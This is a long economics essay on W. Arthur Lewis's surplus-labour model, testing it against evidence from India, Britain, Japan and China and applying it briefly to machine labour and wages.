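A country that has used up its own reserve of labour can still draw on another country's. In the example with 12 units of capital, suppose 148 people who will work for 26 arrive from abroad. There are now 888 workers, as many as 12 units can employ at that wage, so pay falls from 38 back to 26 and profits rise from 22,817 to 32,856. The owners could get the same result without immigrants by moving two units of capital to a country where labour is still abundant at 26. The wage at home would return to 26 because only 10 units would be left.

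Lewis thought that the arrival of 100,000 Puerto Ricans a year had a negligible effect on US wages, but that free immigration from India and China would pull US wages down towards Asian levels. Trade unions in rich countries fought to restrict immigration for this reason. They were much slower to control the export of capital, so Lewis considered exporting capital the easier way for owners to avoid rising wages.

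Lewis added two qualifications. Little capital went to the poorest countries, because an investment earns more where there are already railways, power stations and other industries. Investment abroad can also help workers at home if it makes their imports cheaper. But owners who can move their capital freely have less need to share their gains at home until the reserve of surplus labour has run out everywhere they could invest.

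### Did surplus labour exist?

Basu's *A Theory of Surplus Labour* defines an economy with surplus labour as one that could lose some of its employed workers without total output falling. The economist Theodore Schultz doubted that such economies existed. He saw a possible test in the influenza epidemic of 1918–19, which killed so many people in India that its population was smaller in 1921 than in 1911. If farms had workers to spare, the survivors should have cultivated as much land as before. They sowed less, and Schultz concluded that the people who died had been contributing to output.

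Sen (1967), in *Surplus labour in India*, replied that an epidemic removes workers differently from a factory. An epidemic may kill several members of one family and nobody next door. The first family's land then goes unsown, even if the neighbours have more workers than they need. People who leave for jobs are more likely to come from families that can spare them. Schultz's test therefore could not rule out surplus labour in India, though Sen's reply does not prove that it existed.

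In *Labor Rationing*, Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani came much closer to removing workers as Lewis had imagined. In an experiment covering 64 Indian villages, they invited men to sign up for month-long factory jobs elsewhere and chose at random among those who did. They removed an average of 24 per cent of a village's labour force. In the lean months, village wages and total employment did not change, because people who had been short of work filled the gaps. In the peak months, wages rose immediately and local employment fell.

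Surplus labour in these villages is therefore real but seasonal. More than a quarter of the labour on offer went unused in the lean months. A factory that needed the same people all year would also take them away at harvest time, when labour is not in surplus. The experiment was too short to show whether lean-season wages would stay flat through years of steady recruitment, as Lewis's model predicts.

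Estimates of surplus labour based on how busy people are can be too high. *Surplus Labour in Crop Production (2021)* found that growing crops took up only 8 to 28 per cent of the labour available in a selection of Indian villages. But poor households usually combine farming with several other kinds of work, so the remaining hours are not all idle.

Gollin (2014), in *The Lewis Model*, reviewed sixty years of research and reported that surveys in poor countries almost always find low but positive returns to work. Lewis had answered this objection to surplus labour in 1968. He argued that an hour of farm work does produce something, but when one person leaves, the others work longer, so output may barely fall. He still believed that India or Egypt could move about 10 per cent of its unskilled workers out of subsistence work without much loss of subsistence output. Gollin also cites a 2010 study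 by Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig, who estimated that about 20 per cent of Indian farm workers could leave if farms were of an efficient size, which would require many small farms to merge first.

Lewis also insisted that his model did not depend on a marginal product of zero. Firms can expand at a steady wage as long as more people want jobs at that wage than there are jobs. Suppose the fifth adult on the plot adds 8 units to the harvest instead of none. She still eats 20, so the factory must still pay her 26, and the farm loses 8 units of food when she leaves. With a positive marginal product, industrial growth leaves the country with less food, but it need not change the wage at the start.

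In *The Micro-Economics of "Surplus Labor"*, Ranis likewise argued that a customary wage could last for some time even if farm families chose sensibly between work and leisure. He described the wider dispute as unresolved.

Gollin's evidence on wages and profits is harder to reconcile with the model. Living standards have risen substantially in most poor countries, and rural incomes vary far too much for one subsistence wage to describe them. The model also predicts that profits take a growing share of income until the turning point. But Gollin cites estimates by the economist Alwyn Young in which the shares of labour and capital stayed roughly flat in China from 1978 to 1997 and in four other East Asian economies from 1960 to 1990. In the worked example, the labour share within the capitalist sector can stay flat if firms only add more capital of the same kind, but not if they also adopt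 better techniques, as East Asian firms surely did.

Lewis never fully explained why capital stayed out of subsistence farming. A small loan for tools or irrigation should earn a very high return where people have almost no equipment, and lending on a large scale would raise farm incomes and therefore factory wages. Gollin concluded that Lewis was right about the large productivity gaps within poor countries, but that most of the model's mechanisms conflict with the evidence.

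### Reserves created by force

Lewis's model begins with a crowded countryside, but in some countries governments and settlers created the surplus labour. The 2026 essay in Phenomenal World draws on a 1970 article by Giovanni Arrighi about Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe. Arrighi found that labour was scarce there between 1903 and 1920, and that Lewis's model fitted only briefly in the 1920s, after a long effort to take Africans' land and make them dependent on wages. The essay describes something similar in Brazil, where mechanised farming with state support pushed peasants onto smaller and poorer plots. Wage labour became widespread there only from the 1960s.

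The worked example shows why employers might want such policies. If losing land cuts a family member's share from 20 to 15, and the margin stays at 30 per cent, the capitalist wage falls from 26 to 19.50. Each unit of capital then earns 3,240 instead of 2,738, although no firm has become more productive.

Lewis knew this history, and wrote that every imperial power in modern Africa had impoverished subsistence farming by taking land, forcing people to work, or imposing taxes that drove them into paid jobs. He also observed that plantation owners had no interest in teaching peasants better methods. But he treated these policies as something employers did with an existing reserve of labour, and his model doesn't explain how a country without a reserve acquires one. Rhodesia shows that a large supply of cheap labour can result from a political decision about land. A decision to give land back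 could reverse this, because it would raise the lowest wage people would accept.

### Marx's reserve army

Karl Marx used the term "industrial reserve army" for the people employers could draw on. In his account, capitalism keeps producing the surplus workers it needs to hold down pay, whether or not the population grows. Recessions put people out of work, and firms replace workers with machines when wages rise too far.

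In the worked example, owners with 12 units of capital must pay 38. If they switch to machines that need only 50 workers per unit of capital instead of about 62, the 12 units employ 600 people and the other 140 are left looking for work. Once capital has grown to nearly 15 units, everyone has a job again and firms have a new reason to mechanise. The reserve of unemployed workers shrinks over time only if capital grows faster than the number of workers needed per unit falls.

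Lewis thought that history had settled this question in his favour. The essay in Phenomenal World replies that Marx expected firms to keep re-creating the reserve, without necessarily making it larger. It cites many statistical studies finding that pressure on wages leads firms to adopt labour-saving technology. In the faster-growing poor countries, firms also adopted methods that needed less and less labour, and people who had left the land ended up in informal work in the cities. In 1979 Lewis acknowledged that surplus labour had lasted longer than he expected. He blamed population growth, arguing that a country whose population grew by 3 per cent a year could not avoid it.

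The studies of wage pressure support part of Marx's mechanism. They show that expensive labour encourages firms to mechanise, but not that mechanisation destroys jobs faster than investment creates them. Population growth and Marx's mechanism can also operate at the same time, so we cannot infer from the persistence of informal work in cities which of them caused it.

### Which version fits machines

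Lewis's wage arithmetic applies to a reserve of machines with little change. The price of machine labour replaces the wage of 26. The dispute over whether surplus farm workers have zero marginal product does not matter here, because the machines are not drawn from farms.

Marx's explanation of where the reserve comes from fits machines better than Lewis's does, because investment in machines adds to the reserve instead of using it up. Marx still relied on unemployed people to hold down wages, but machines could do so even if everyone had a job, as the vendor's quote held down Ana's wage.

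Neither theory provides a floor for the machine price. Lewis's firms could not pay less than 20, because workers would have gone back to the farm. The machine price does not depend on what a person needs to live on, so it could fall to 10. People with land would then live on their 20 rather than compete with the machine, while people with nothing to go back to might have to accept 10.

A reserve of machine labour might still have something like Ranis and Fei's shortage point. In their model, factories' costs start to rise when there is no longer enough cheap food for the workers, long before the countryside is empty. Machines need electricity and computer chips, and if these became scarce, the price of machine labour would rise.

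## When surplus labour ran out in Britain and Japan

Lewis's model predicts that unskilled pay stays flat for years and then begins a lasting rise. Economists have looked for that turning point in the histories of now-rich countries to learn how long workers waited for the rise and what caused it. Their dates for Japan differ by more than forty years, largely because they used different tests.

### Four tests

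Economists look for four signs that surplus labour has run out:

- Unskilled pay, after allowing for prices, rises and keeps rising.
- The marginal product of farm workers catches up with their wage, which custom had held above it.
- The gap between skilled and unskilled pay narrows, because firms can no longer hire all the unskilled people they want at the old wage.
- The labour share rises, because profits no longer take nearly all the gains from higher productivity.

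These signs can appear years apart. In the village of 100 people that illustrated Ranis and Fei's model, factory pay starts to rise once 30 people have left, and farm marginal product catches up with the farm wage once about 55 have left. If two people leave each year, the first happens in year 15 and the second in about year 28. Suppose unskilled factory pay grows by 1 per cent a year from year 15 and by 3 per cent from year 28, while skilled factory pay grows by 2 per cent a year throughout. Suppose also that new machines raise output per factory worker by 3.5 per cent a year until year 40 and by 2 per cent after that.

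| Test | Year of the turning point |
|---|---|
| Unskilled pay starts to rise | 15 |
| Farm marginal product catches up with the farm wage | 28 |
| Gap between skilled and unskilled pay starts to narrow | 28 |
| Labour share starts to rise | 40 |

Between years 28 and 40, unskilled workers do better than ever before, but the labour share keeps falling because output per worker grows faster than anyone's pay.

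Even the simplest test, rising unskilled pay, can mislead. Ranis (2012) pointed out in *Labor Surplus Revisited* that custom links farm pay to the average harvest per person, so pay rises slowly whenever farming improves, even when there are plenty of spare workers. In wage data, this kind of surplus looks much like an ordinary labour market in which employers must pay a little more each year to hire more people. Ranis therefore preferred to check whether farm wages lag far behind farm productivity. A wartime boom can also raise pay for a few years without using up the surplus, and an economist writing during the boom could not know it would end.

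Islam and Yokota (2008) noted in *Lewis Growth Model and China's Industrialization* that researchers also have to choose which industries represent Lewis's two sectors and whose wage to follow.

### Engels' pause in Britain

Lewis built his model drawing on histories of the Industrial Revolution that described a large surplus of cheap rural labour, which grew as landowners enclosed common land, according to St John (2025) in *The Lewis Model of Economic Development*. British wages fit the pattern his model predicts. Islam and Yokota cite a series by the economic historian Jeffrey Williamson in which unskilled pay in England stays roughly flat for about forty years before it rises.

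The economic historian Robert Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compared pay with output. Between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose by 46 per cent, and the average real wage rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book on the English working class described factory owners growing rich while their workers stayed poor. His estimates of annual growth show when the pause was deepest:

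| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

In Britain, the average real wage did not begin to rise until about 1830. The labour share fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to about half by the middle of the nineteenth, and did not recover until about 1900. The rate of profit roughly doubled over the first half of the nineteenth century.

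The four tests give no single date for Britain. Real wages point to the 1830s or 1840s, and the labour share to about 1850. The pay gap gives no date, because pay in different occupations seems to have kept the same proportions throughout the Industrial Revolution. The farm test hardly applies, because only 36 per cent of British workers were in agriculture in 1801. Whichever date is right, pay began to rise decades before most working men had the vote.

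### The dispute over British wages and prices

Allen's figures depend on estimates of wages, prices and output that other historians dispute. He took his wage estimates from Charles Feinstein and his output estimates from Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley. Gregory Clark estimated that wages grew faster than Feinstein thought and that output grew more slowly, so that workers gained more than anyone else from the Industrial Revolution.

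Much of the difference between Feinstein's and Clark's estimates of real wages comes from their price indexes. Allen combined what he judged the best parts of the two indexes, and the result was much closer to Feinstein's. He also showed that Clark's series contains a pause in real wage growth, although the labour share falls by less than it does with Feinstein's.

Clark put national income in 1801 well above earlier estimates, which makes growth after that date look slower. He thought people had evaded more tax than earlier historians assumed, because rents in charity records were higher than those in tax returns. Allen replied that the charity records covered new lettings, whose rents run ahead of the average when prices are rising, as they were during the Napoleonic Wars.

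This defence makes a pause likely, but the exact figures are less certain. Estimates of real output exist for only five years between 1760 and 1860, and Allen filled in the rest. He also did not adjust for evidence that people worked longer years as industry grew, so some of the rise in output per worker may reflect more work.

Crafts accepted that living standards lagged behind output but raised a different objection. He found that the labour share changed little, because pay kept up with productivity when measured against the prices of what workers produced instead of what they bought. If a weaver produces 20 per cent more cloth, the price of cloth stays the same and her pay rises by 20 per cent, her share of the value of her output is unchanged. But she can afford no more than before if bread and rent also go up by 20 per cent. Crafts concluded that this period is not a historical example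 of labour-saving technology badly damaging the labour share.

To check whether relative prices explained his result, Allen had measured the labour share in each year's prices. It fell from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841, less than in his main series. The size of the fall matters for bargaining because, if Crafts is right, the pause came mostly from the cost of living and much less from employers' power to hold down pay.

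### Why British pay caught up

Allen agreed with Lewis that there was a long pause in wage growth, but did not think surplus farm labour had caused it. He argued that agriculture was too small a part of the British economy, whereas it employed 75 to 80 per cent of workers in the countries Lewis was describing. He also denied that enclosure had driven workers off the land, and pointed out that poor relief paid men to stay in the countryside. British wages also stagnated at a high level, which only the Low Countries matched in eighteenth-century Europe and Asia.

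Allen's explanation is that capital was scarce. New technology let each worker do more, which had the same effect as adding workers, and this extra effective labour needed buildings, machines and towns. Firms could not easily make do with less capital, and Allen estimated that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour was only about 0.2 in 1810, partly because every new city job required housing and other infrastructure.

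Capital was scarce and earned high profits, which funded the investment that eventually ended the scarcity. Business owners saved about a fifth of their profits, while workers on average saved nothing. As profits took a larger share of national income, investment rose from about 6 per cent of output in 1760 to 11 per cent in the 1830s and 1840s. By the middle of the century, capital was growing as fast as effective labour, and from then on higher productivity raised wages too.

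Allen used his model to test other explanations. When he removed population growth, wages kept up with output for almost the whole period, so a growing population was necessary for the pause in wage growth. It was not sufficient, because the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising strongly. When he held technical progress at its pre-industrial rate, neither growth nor rising inequality occurred.

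Other historians blame the pause on bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food prices high until 1846. They credit the recovery partly to cheap American grain and emigration. Allen's model leaves all of these out and still reproduces the wage rise after 1870, which suggests they weren't essential but doesn't show how much they contributed. The model's errors were larger after 1860, when trade had opened up and millions were leaving for North America and Australasia.

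The model's fit also depends partly on the disputed wage evidence. Allen set the model up to match the shares of labour, capital and land in 1770 and 1860, so it can be tested only on the timing of the changes between those years and on the decades after 1860, which it tracked less closely. His low estimate of the elasticity of substitution comes from the same shares. If the labour share barely moved, as Crafts found, the evidence for that low elasticity is weaker, and so is Allen's explanation of the pause.

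On Allen's account, higher profits led to higher pay because they were invested in new capital that took workers to operate. If capital had been a close substitute for labour, with an elasticity of substitution above 1, the same investment would have lowered the labour share. The British recovery is therefore a good precedent for AI only if investment in AI also increases the need for workers.

### Japan: 1917 or 1960

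The economist Kazushi Ohkawa and the historian Henry Rosovsky dated the start of modern economic growth in Japan to 1886. Fei and Ranis put the turning point, when surplus labour ran out, at about 1917, so workers waited some 30 years for it. Ryoshin Minami put it around 1960, a wait of more than 70 years. Lewis himself suggested the 1950s, though he knew that real wages had risen after the First World War.

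In the model that Fei and Ranis applied to Japan, industrial pay starts to rise when farm pay begins to follow marginal product. Ohkawa, in *Agriculture and the Turning-Points in Economic Growth*, thought they had mistaken a boom for a trend. Investment had surged from 1905, and the First World War then caused a temporary shortage of workers. Money wages rose, and after the war prices fell faster than wages, so real wages went up. Ohkawa also found it implausible that farming had modernised by 1917, because most Japanese economists still considered it backward in the 1960s.

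Fei and Ranis had also used estimates of capital per industrial worker. Firms have little reason to give each worker more equipment while labour stays cheap, so a rise in capital per worker can mark the end of the surplus. Critics rejected these estimates because they were based on equipment wearing out implausibly fast.

In *The Turning Point in the Japanese Economy* (1968), Minami criticised Fei and Ranis's conclusions and used several tests of his own. Two years later, in *Further Considerations on the Turning Point in the Japanese Economy (II)*, he compared farm wages with the marginal product of farm labour. Nobody can observe marginal product directly, so he estimated the percentage by which the harvest grows when labour grows by 1 per cent, and multiplied that by average output per worker. He combined this with other evidence on pay and employment.

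| Test | Before the Second World War | After the war |
|---|---|---|
| Farm wage compared with marginal product | More than double in almost every year | About equal |
| Farm wages when the economy slowed | Fell in 1919–31 | Rose faster in 1961–64 than in the boom before |
| Gap between skilled and unskilled pay | Opened in the 1920s | Narrowed from the early 1960s |
| Farm employment | Steady, apart from a sharp fall in 1914–18 | Fell steadily |

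Minami considered the comparison of wages with marginal product his most rigorous test, but it is weaker than it looks. By his figures, farm pay was roughly 70 per cent of average output per worker both before and after the war. The result changes because he estimated, using different data and methods for the two periods, that 1 per cent more labour raised the harvest by 0.34 per cent before the war and 0.71 per cent after it. Ueno and Kinoshita estimated 0.41 per cent for 1920 to 1961, leaving out the years around the war. With that figure, pay would have been about 70 per cent above marginal product in both periods, and the test would show no turning point.

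Even if Minami's estimates are right, this test shows only that the surplus ended some time after the late 1930s, because farm wages already matched marginal product in the early 1950s, when his postwar figures begin. His date of around 1960 comes from the other evidence, which does not depend on estimating marginal product. The supply of farm workers to other industries became less elastic between 1958 and 1959. In about 1961 the number of job seekers, excluding new graduates, fell to roughly the number of vacancies, which Minami believed had never happened before in Japan.

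As in Britain, the date when surplus labour ran out in Japan depends on which prices are used to adjust wages. When Minami divided farm wages by the price of farm products, they were nearly constant until about 1916 and then rose until 1930, which fits Fei and Ranis's date. When he divided them by consumer prices, they rose from 1905 to 1919 and fell from 1919 to 1931. In the 1920s, hired labour therefore became more expensive for farmers relative to the price of their products, even though workers could buy less with their wages.

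The fall after 1919 is the best reason to prefer the later date. If surplus labour had run out in 1917, unskilled workers should not have lost ground for more than a decade afterwards. Women in textile mills fared much as farm workers did. Skilled workers' real pay kept rising through the 1920s, at about the same rate as after the Second World War, so the long wait for higher pay fell mostly on the unskilled.

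### What ended Japan's surplus

Minami attributed the end of surplus labour mostly to industrial growth. After the war, firms wanted so many more workers that the farm labour force shrank, which pushed up farm wages and then factory wages, as the model predicts. Ohkawa's investment figures support this account. Fixed investment rose from about 14 or 15 per cent of national output between 1890 and 1905 to about 40 per cent by 1960–61.

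Japan's investment was also high before the war, at 30 per cent of output in 1938, but there was no lasting decline in farm employment. Families and the law may have kept people on the land. Fumio Hayashi and Edward Prescott argued that the prewar Civil Code gave the male head of a household authority that obstructed migration (summarised in Canon Institute for Global Studies, 2015). Postwar reforms weakened that authority, and people moved much faster from farming into more productive work.

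Minami interpreted the steady farm population differently. Before the war, more people left farming when industry was booming, which suggests that the number leaving depended on the jobs available elsewhere. He thought it was a coincidence that industry needed about as many people as the natural increase in farm families supplied. Both explanations can be partly true. Custom could have kept eldest sons at home to inherit the farm, while the prospects for their brothers and sisters depended on how many factories were hiring.

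In Lewis's model, farm workers' pay rises because factories run short of people to hire. If family authority was instead keeping people on farms, factories could not draw freely on the surplus labour, and reform raised farm workers' pay by giving them a better alternative. In that case, a legal change made their pay rise sooner.

The occupation authorities also carried out a land reform that broke up the old landlord system and strengthened owner-farmers. Ohkawa thought that this reform and the end of the eldest son's exclusive inheritance had done much to change farming but had also helped small farms survive. Land reform may therefore have kept some people on the land while other reforms let people leave. Minami's figures cannot separate the effects of reform from those of the war, because both fall in the gap between his prewar and postwar data.

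### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea and Taiwan industrialised later than Japan. *China's Turning Point from an East Asian Perspective* treats both as having passed the turning point, while Ranis more cautiously wrote that they may have done so. Islam and Yokota report that, in wage data compiled by Fei and Ranis, farm marginal product grew much faster than wages in both places, as the model predicts while a surplus is running down. But Ho (1972), in *Development with Surplus Population*, used Taiwan to criticise the Lewis model and its assumption that labour supply is infinitely elastic in the early stages of growth. The evidence from Fei and Ranis also has the same weakness as Minami's, since it depends on an estimate of marginal product that a different method could change.

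## When surplus labour ran out in China

In about 2004, factories on China's coast began to report that they could not hire enough workers, although more than half of the rural workforce was still farming. The economist Cai Fang took these shortages as a sign that China had reached the Lewis turning point. *China Has Reached the Lewis Turning Point* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2010) dated it to about 2003, when pay in poor villages began to climb. Others thought it had not come. *The Puzzle of Migrant Labour Shortage and Rural Labour Surplus in China* (Knight, Deng and Li, 2010) and *Has China run out of surplus labour?* (Golley and Meng) found that many people in the countryside could still have moved. Mitali Das and Papa N'Diaye, economists at the International Monetary Fund, forecast in *Finance & Development* (2013) that China would run short of workers between 2020 and 2025.

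| Who | Data | Test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai | Official figures on rural workers and the labour each crop needs | How many people can farming spare? | Few; turning point about 2004 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Day wages in villages in six provinces | Does pay rise even in the slack season? | Yes, from about 2003 |
| Knight and colleagues | Household surveys, 2002 and 2007 | How many people who stayed resemble those who left? | Over 80 million; no neat turning point |
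| Golley and Meng | Unskilled urban pay, 2000–2009 | Did a shortage of workers cause the raises? | Little sign of it |
| Das and N'Diaye | National labour supply and demand | When does demand overtake supply? | 2020–2025 |

### Counting the people left on farms

Cai's calculation, as Knight and colleagues describe it, began with 485 million rural workers and subtracted the 230 million who had other jobs, leaving 255 million farm workers. It then used official figures for the days of labour that each crop and animal needs. If a full-time farmer works 230 days a year, farming needed 180 million people, so 75 million were surplus. The surplus rises to 125 million if a full-time farmer works 320 days a year and falls to 25 million if she works 180.

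Nobody can say which number of days is right, since people with little land may work 180 days because they have nothing else worth doing. These people are surplus labour in Lewis's sense, but the calculation counts them as fully employed.

Knight and colleagues avoided the problem by looking at who migrated. They used age, sex, education, health, family and land to predict how likely each rural worker was to leave for a city job. By their estimate, more than 80 million people who had stayed at home in 2007 had been at least 30 per cent likely to leave. The estimate is rough, since the same method wrongly predicted that 36 per cent of actual migrants would stay. It also doesn't show whether the 80 million would have moved at the going wage, as Lewis's model requires.

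### Pay in poor villages

Zhang and colleagues thought wages were a more reliable sign of surplus labour than headcounts. They surveyed 88 villages in three of the poorest counties of Gansu, a north-western province. Villages so far from the factories should be the last to run out of spare workers, so a shortage there would suggest a shortage everywhere. Harvest pay can rise even in a village with spare workers, as it did in the Indian experiment by Breza and colleagues, so Zhang's team also asked about slack-season pay.

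| | 1993 | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest wage (yuan a day, 2006 prices) | 17.0 | 13.8 | 17.2 | 26.8 |
| Slack-season wage (yuan a day, 2006 prices) | 12.8 | 10.3 | 12.9 | 19.1 |
| Workers employed outside the county | 16.8% | 21.5% | 28.1% | 40.5% |

After ten years without gains, pay rose by about 16 per cent a year at harvest and 14 per cent a year in the slack season. In a separate survey of villages in five other provinces, men's day wages also jumped, from 23.4 yuan in 2004 to 42.7 in 2007.

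This is the best evidence for an early turning point, though village leaders and accountants supplied the Gansu wages, partly from memory. The timing also coincides with a policy change in 2004, when the government began abolishing the tax on farming and raising farm subsidies. Lewis had recognised that when farming pays better, factories must offer higher wages, even if there is still surplus labour. Zhang and colleagues controlled for differences between villages in roads, schooling, land and crops, but that cannot remove the effect of a policy that reached every village at once.

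The subsidies look too small to explain the jump. Meng (2015), in *Harnessing China's Untapped Labor Supply*, puts them at about 360 yuan a year for each rural worker even in 2013, which is roughly two weeks' pay at the Gansu harvest rate of 2006. The end of the tax and higher crop prices would add to that. Knight and colleagues found that migrants' pay grew by 11.2 per cent a year between 2002 and 2007 after allowing for their characteristics and local city pay, and by 7 per cent after also allowing for what they could have earned at home. Better prospects in the village therefore account for a good part of the rise in migrants' pay, but not all.

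Some of the contrary evidence ends in 2004, too early to settle the matter. In slides also titled *Has China Run Out of Surplus Labour?*, Meng examined factory payrolls in Guangdong, the southern province where many migrants work. Pay for comparable workers was only about 1.5 per cent higher in 2004 than in 2000. The model predicts this slow growth before a turning point, and the finding is compatible with a jump afterwards. The sample was also small, because only seven of the 32 factories selected agreed to take part.

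*Labor Market Developments in China* rejects the surplus-labour framework. It reports that rural and urban wages grew together without a sudden break, and explains this by ordinary supply and demand as the government lifted limits on workers' movement.

### How household registration makes workers scarce

China registers every household as rural or urban under a system called *hukou*, which took its present form in 1958. For about thirty years the government used it to keep villagers out of the cities. It later let them come to work but still limited their access to welfare and public services. According to China Labour Bulletin's *Migrant workers and their children*, even some people born in a city count as rural migrants.

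Meng argues that these rules caused the shortage. Migrants who cannot settle with their families go home to marry, have children or care for sick parents. On average they spend fewer than ten years of a working life of about 35 in the city. If 15 million people arrive each year and stay for ten years, the cities have 150 million migrants. If they stayed for twenty years, the cities would eventually have 300 million, with no rise in yearly arrivals. Golley and Meng thought that different rules could produce an increase this large, through longer stays, more arrivals or both.

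The effect of the rules is clearest in women's migration. In the villages that Zhang and colleagues studied outside Gansu, only 3 per cent of women over 45 worked outside their home county, compared with 14 per cent of men. In a slide presentation, Meng estimates that letting families move together could raise the share of rural workers who migrate from 20 per cent to as much as 27 per cent, and the share among women from 13 to 24 per cent.

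A labour reserve can therefore be large and still be inelastic. A 40-year-old mother who adds almost nothing to the harvest will refuse a factory job, even at 10 per cent higher pay, if her child has no school place in the city and her parents have no one else to look after them. The factory must offer much more or compete for young, single workers, as Chinese factories did. Employers who face many such refusals have to raise pay, and an economist who sees only the raises might conclude that the villages have no surplus workers left.

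*Hukou* alone cannot explain the timing, because the rules were stricter in the 1990s, when village pay was flat. Demand for migrants must also have risen. In the slides, Meng points to China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001, which opened foreign markets to its factories. Growing demand and restricted supply together would explain both rising pay and the people left behind.

Rural registration also protects migrants in one respect, because their households keep rights to village land. The Chinese newspaper article *河南农民工市民化进程稳步推进* reports a survey of migrants in Henan province in which only 12.5 per cent had moved their registration to a town and 48 per cent did not want to. Among those who were unwilling or unsure, the most common worry was losing their land rights. Migrants with land can return to it if city pay is too low, which sets a floor on the pay they will accept.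 A reform that made them give up their land in exchange for city status could increase the supply of urban workers while weakening each worker's outside option.

### Did the forecast shortage arrive?

Das and N'Diaye counted everyone who was unemployed or wanted more hours. They estimated a surplus of 151 million people in 2010 and expected it to fall to 33 million by 2020, then become a shortage of 27 million by 2025. Most of the change came from the ageing of the population. Higher birth rates would barely have delayed the turning point, since babies take some twenty years to reach the labour market, but it would have come about five years later if more adults had looked for work.

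The workforce has aged, but a general labour shortage has not followed. The National Bureau of Statistics (2026) counted 301 million rural migrant workers in 2025, including 121 million who had non-farm jobs in their home townships. The total grew by only 0.5 per cent, and 32 per cent of the workers were over 50. Yet their average pay rose by just 2.3 per cent, to 5,075 yuan a month, when it should have risen much faster in a labour shortage.

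In 2025, rural migrant workers' pay rose by no more than 3 per cent in any of the six main industries that employ them, and by 0.5 per cent in retail and wholesale. Their move from construction into worse-paid services therefore cannot be the main reason for slow pay growth that year, although Caixin Global's *China's Rural Migrant Workers Age as Shift to Services Weighs on Pay* (2026) gives that explanation. *Back to Cheap Labour?* finds that wage growth in informal, low-skilled work has declined steadily since the mid-2010s.

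The gap between skilled and unskilled pay, which should narrow after a turning point, is widening again. In 2025 pay at larger firms rose 5 per cent for professional and technical staff and 2.8 per cent for production workers, according to the National Bureau of Statistics.

Unemployment is concentrated among the young. *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* (Cheng, 2026) reported that 18.9 per cent of 16- to 24-year-olds in the urban labour force, excluding students, were unemployed in August, matching the highest rate since the present method began. August is when new graduates start looking for work, and by October the rate had eased to 17.2 per cent (TMTPost, 2026). Among people aged 30 to 59 it was 3.9 per cent (Xinhua, *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall*, 2026). Many of the unemployed are therefore not the farmhands of Lewis's model,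 and the young people whom factories say they lack may not want factory jobs.

Das and N'Diaye assumed that economic growth would follow its trend, but investment in property and infrastructure weakened, which reduced demand for construction workers. Their forecast of labour supply may have been roughly right and their forecast of demand too high. Cambridge Industrial Innovation Policy warns that if cities cannot absorb migrants, some may go back to the countryside. A reserve of surplus labour that seemed to have run out can therefore partly refill, as Japan's seemed to in the 1920s. But migrant pay is still rising, though slowly, so China has not returned to the flat wages of the 1990s.

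### Did scarcity give workers leverage?

In May 2010, workers at a Honda transmission plant in Foshan, Guangdong, went on strike over pay. Honda's car factories in China depended on the plant and soon had to stop too. Within three weeks the strikers had won raises of roughly a quarter to a third, and strikes had spread to other car parts suppliers.

China allows only one union federation, which answers to the Communist Party. Officials from its local branch scuffled with the Honda strikers, who were asking to elect their own representatives. The strikers won without a union's help because a stoppage cost Honda far more than the raise. A shortage of workers made them harder to replace, and their position in the supply chain let them halt production. A migrant who served tables in the same city might have been just as hard to replace but would not have had that power.

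Scarcity also seems to have changed what workers asked for. The labour economist Lu Ming told China Economic Review's *Labor 2.0* that older migrants had asked only about pay, while younger ones first asked about rest days and overtime.

Governments raised pay as well. Thirty provinces increased their minimum wages in 2010, by an average of 22.8 per cent. Strikes cannot explain all of this, because Guangdong's increase took effect on 1 May, before the Honda strike began, and the authorities had frozen minimum wages during the financial crisis. The national plan for 2011 to 2015 then called for rises of at least 13 per cent a year. Meng thinks that officials also acted because they believed cheap labour had run out, and that coastal cities used the minimum wage to drive out firms with low profit margins.

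The minimum wage had less effect on migrants' pay when workers were easier to find. Knight and colleagues cite a study of five large cities in which the minimum rose by 38 per cent after inflation between 2001 and 2005, while migrants' pay rose by 6 per cent. The share of migrants earning less than the minimum grew from 11 to 16 per cent. By the time of Meng's surveys, in 2008–2013, many migrants' first pay was exactly the legal minimum, especially on the coast. More than 60 per cent of 356 firms in the Pearl River Delta, Guangdong's manufacturing centre, gave the minimum wage as one reason for raising pay in 2013. Scarcity may not be the only cause of the change, because stiffer fines, introduced in 2004, probably helped.

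Whatever the cause of their rising pay, migrants did not gain a larger share of what they produced. Migrant pay fell from 76 per cent of the average wage in formal urban workplaces in 2003 to 65 per cent in 2009, according to Knight and colleagues. Das and N'Diaye reported that wages across the economy had grown by about 15 per cent a year for a decade, but that productivity had grown faster and profits had risen. Scarcity and occasional strikes raised pay, but neither gave workers a lasting say in how firms divided the gains. These workers also could not vote out a government, which makes China a useful case for the later question of political voice.

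### China as a reserve for foreign employers

Chinese villagers were also a reserve of labour that employers in rich countries could draw on instead of workers at home. Lewis had expected owners of capital to find it easier to send capital abroad than to bring workers in, and by the 1990s a US retailer could buy from a Chinese factory instead of an American one. US imports from China rose more than twelvefold between 1991 and 2007.

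David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson measured the effect in *The China Syndrome* (2013). They divided the United States into 722 local labour markets and compared those that made the goods China was exporting with those that did not. A boom in American demand could also draw in imports, so they used China's exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the import growth caused by changes in China.

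For every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per US worker over a decade, the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points and average weekly pay fell by about 0.75 per cent. Imports per worker rose by about $1,800 between 2000 and 2007, which would imply a fall of about 1.1 percentage points in the manufacturing share if China's growing capacity had caused the whole increase. After allowing for the part caused by American demand, Autor and colleagues estimated that Chinese competition caused about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment from 1990 to 2007.

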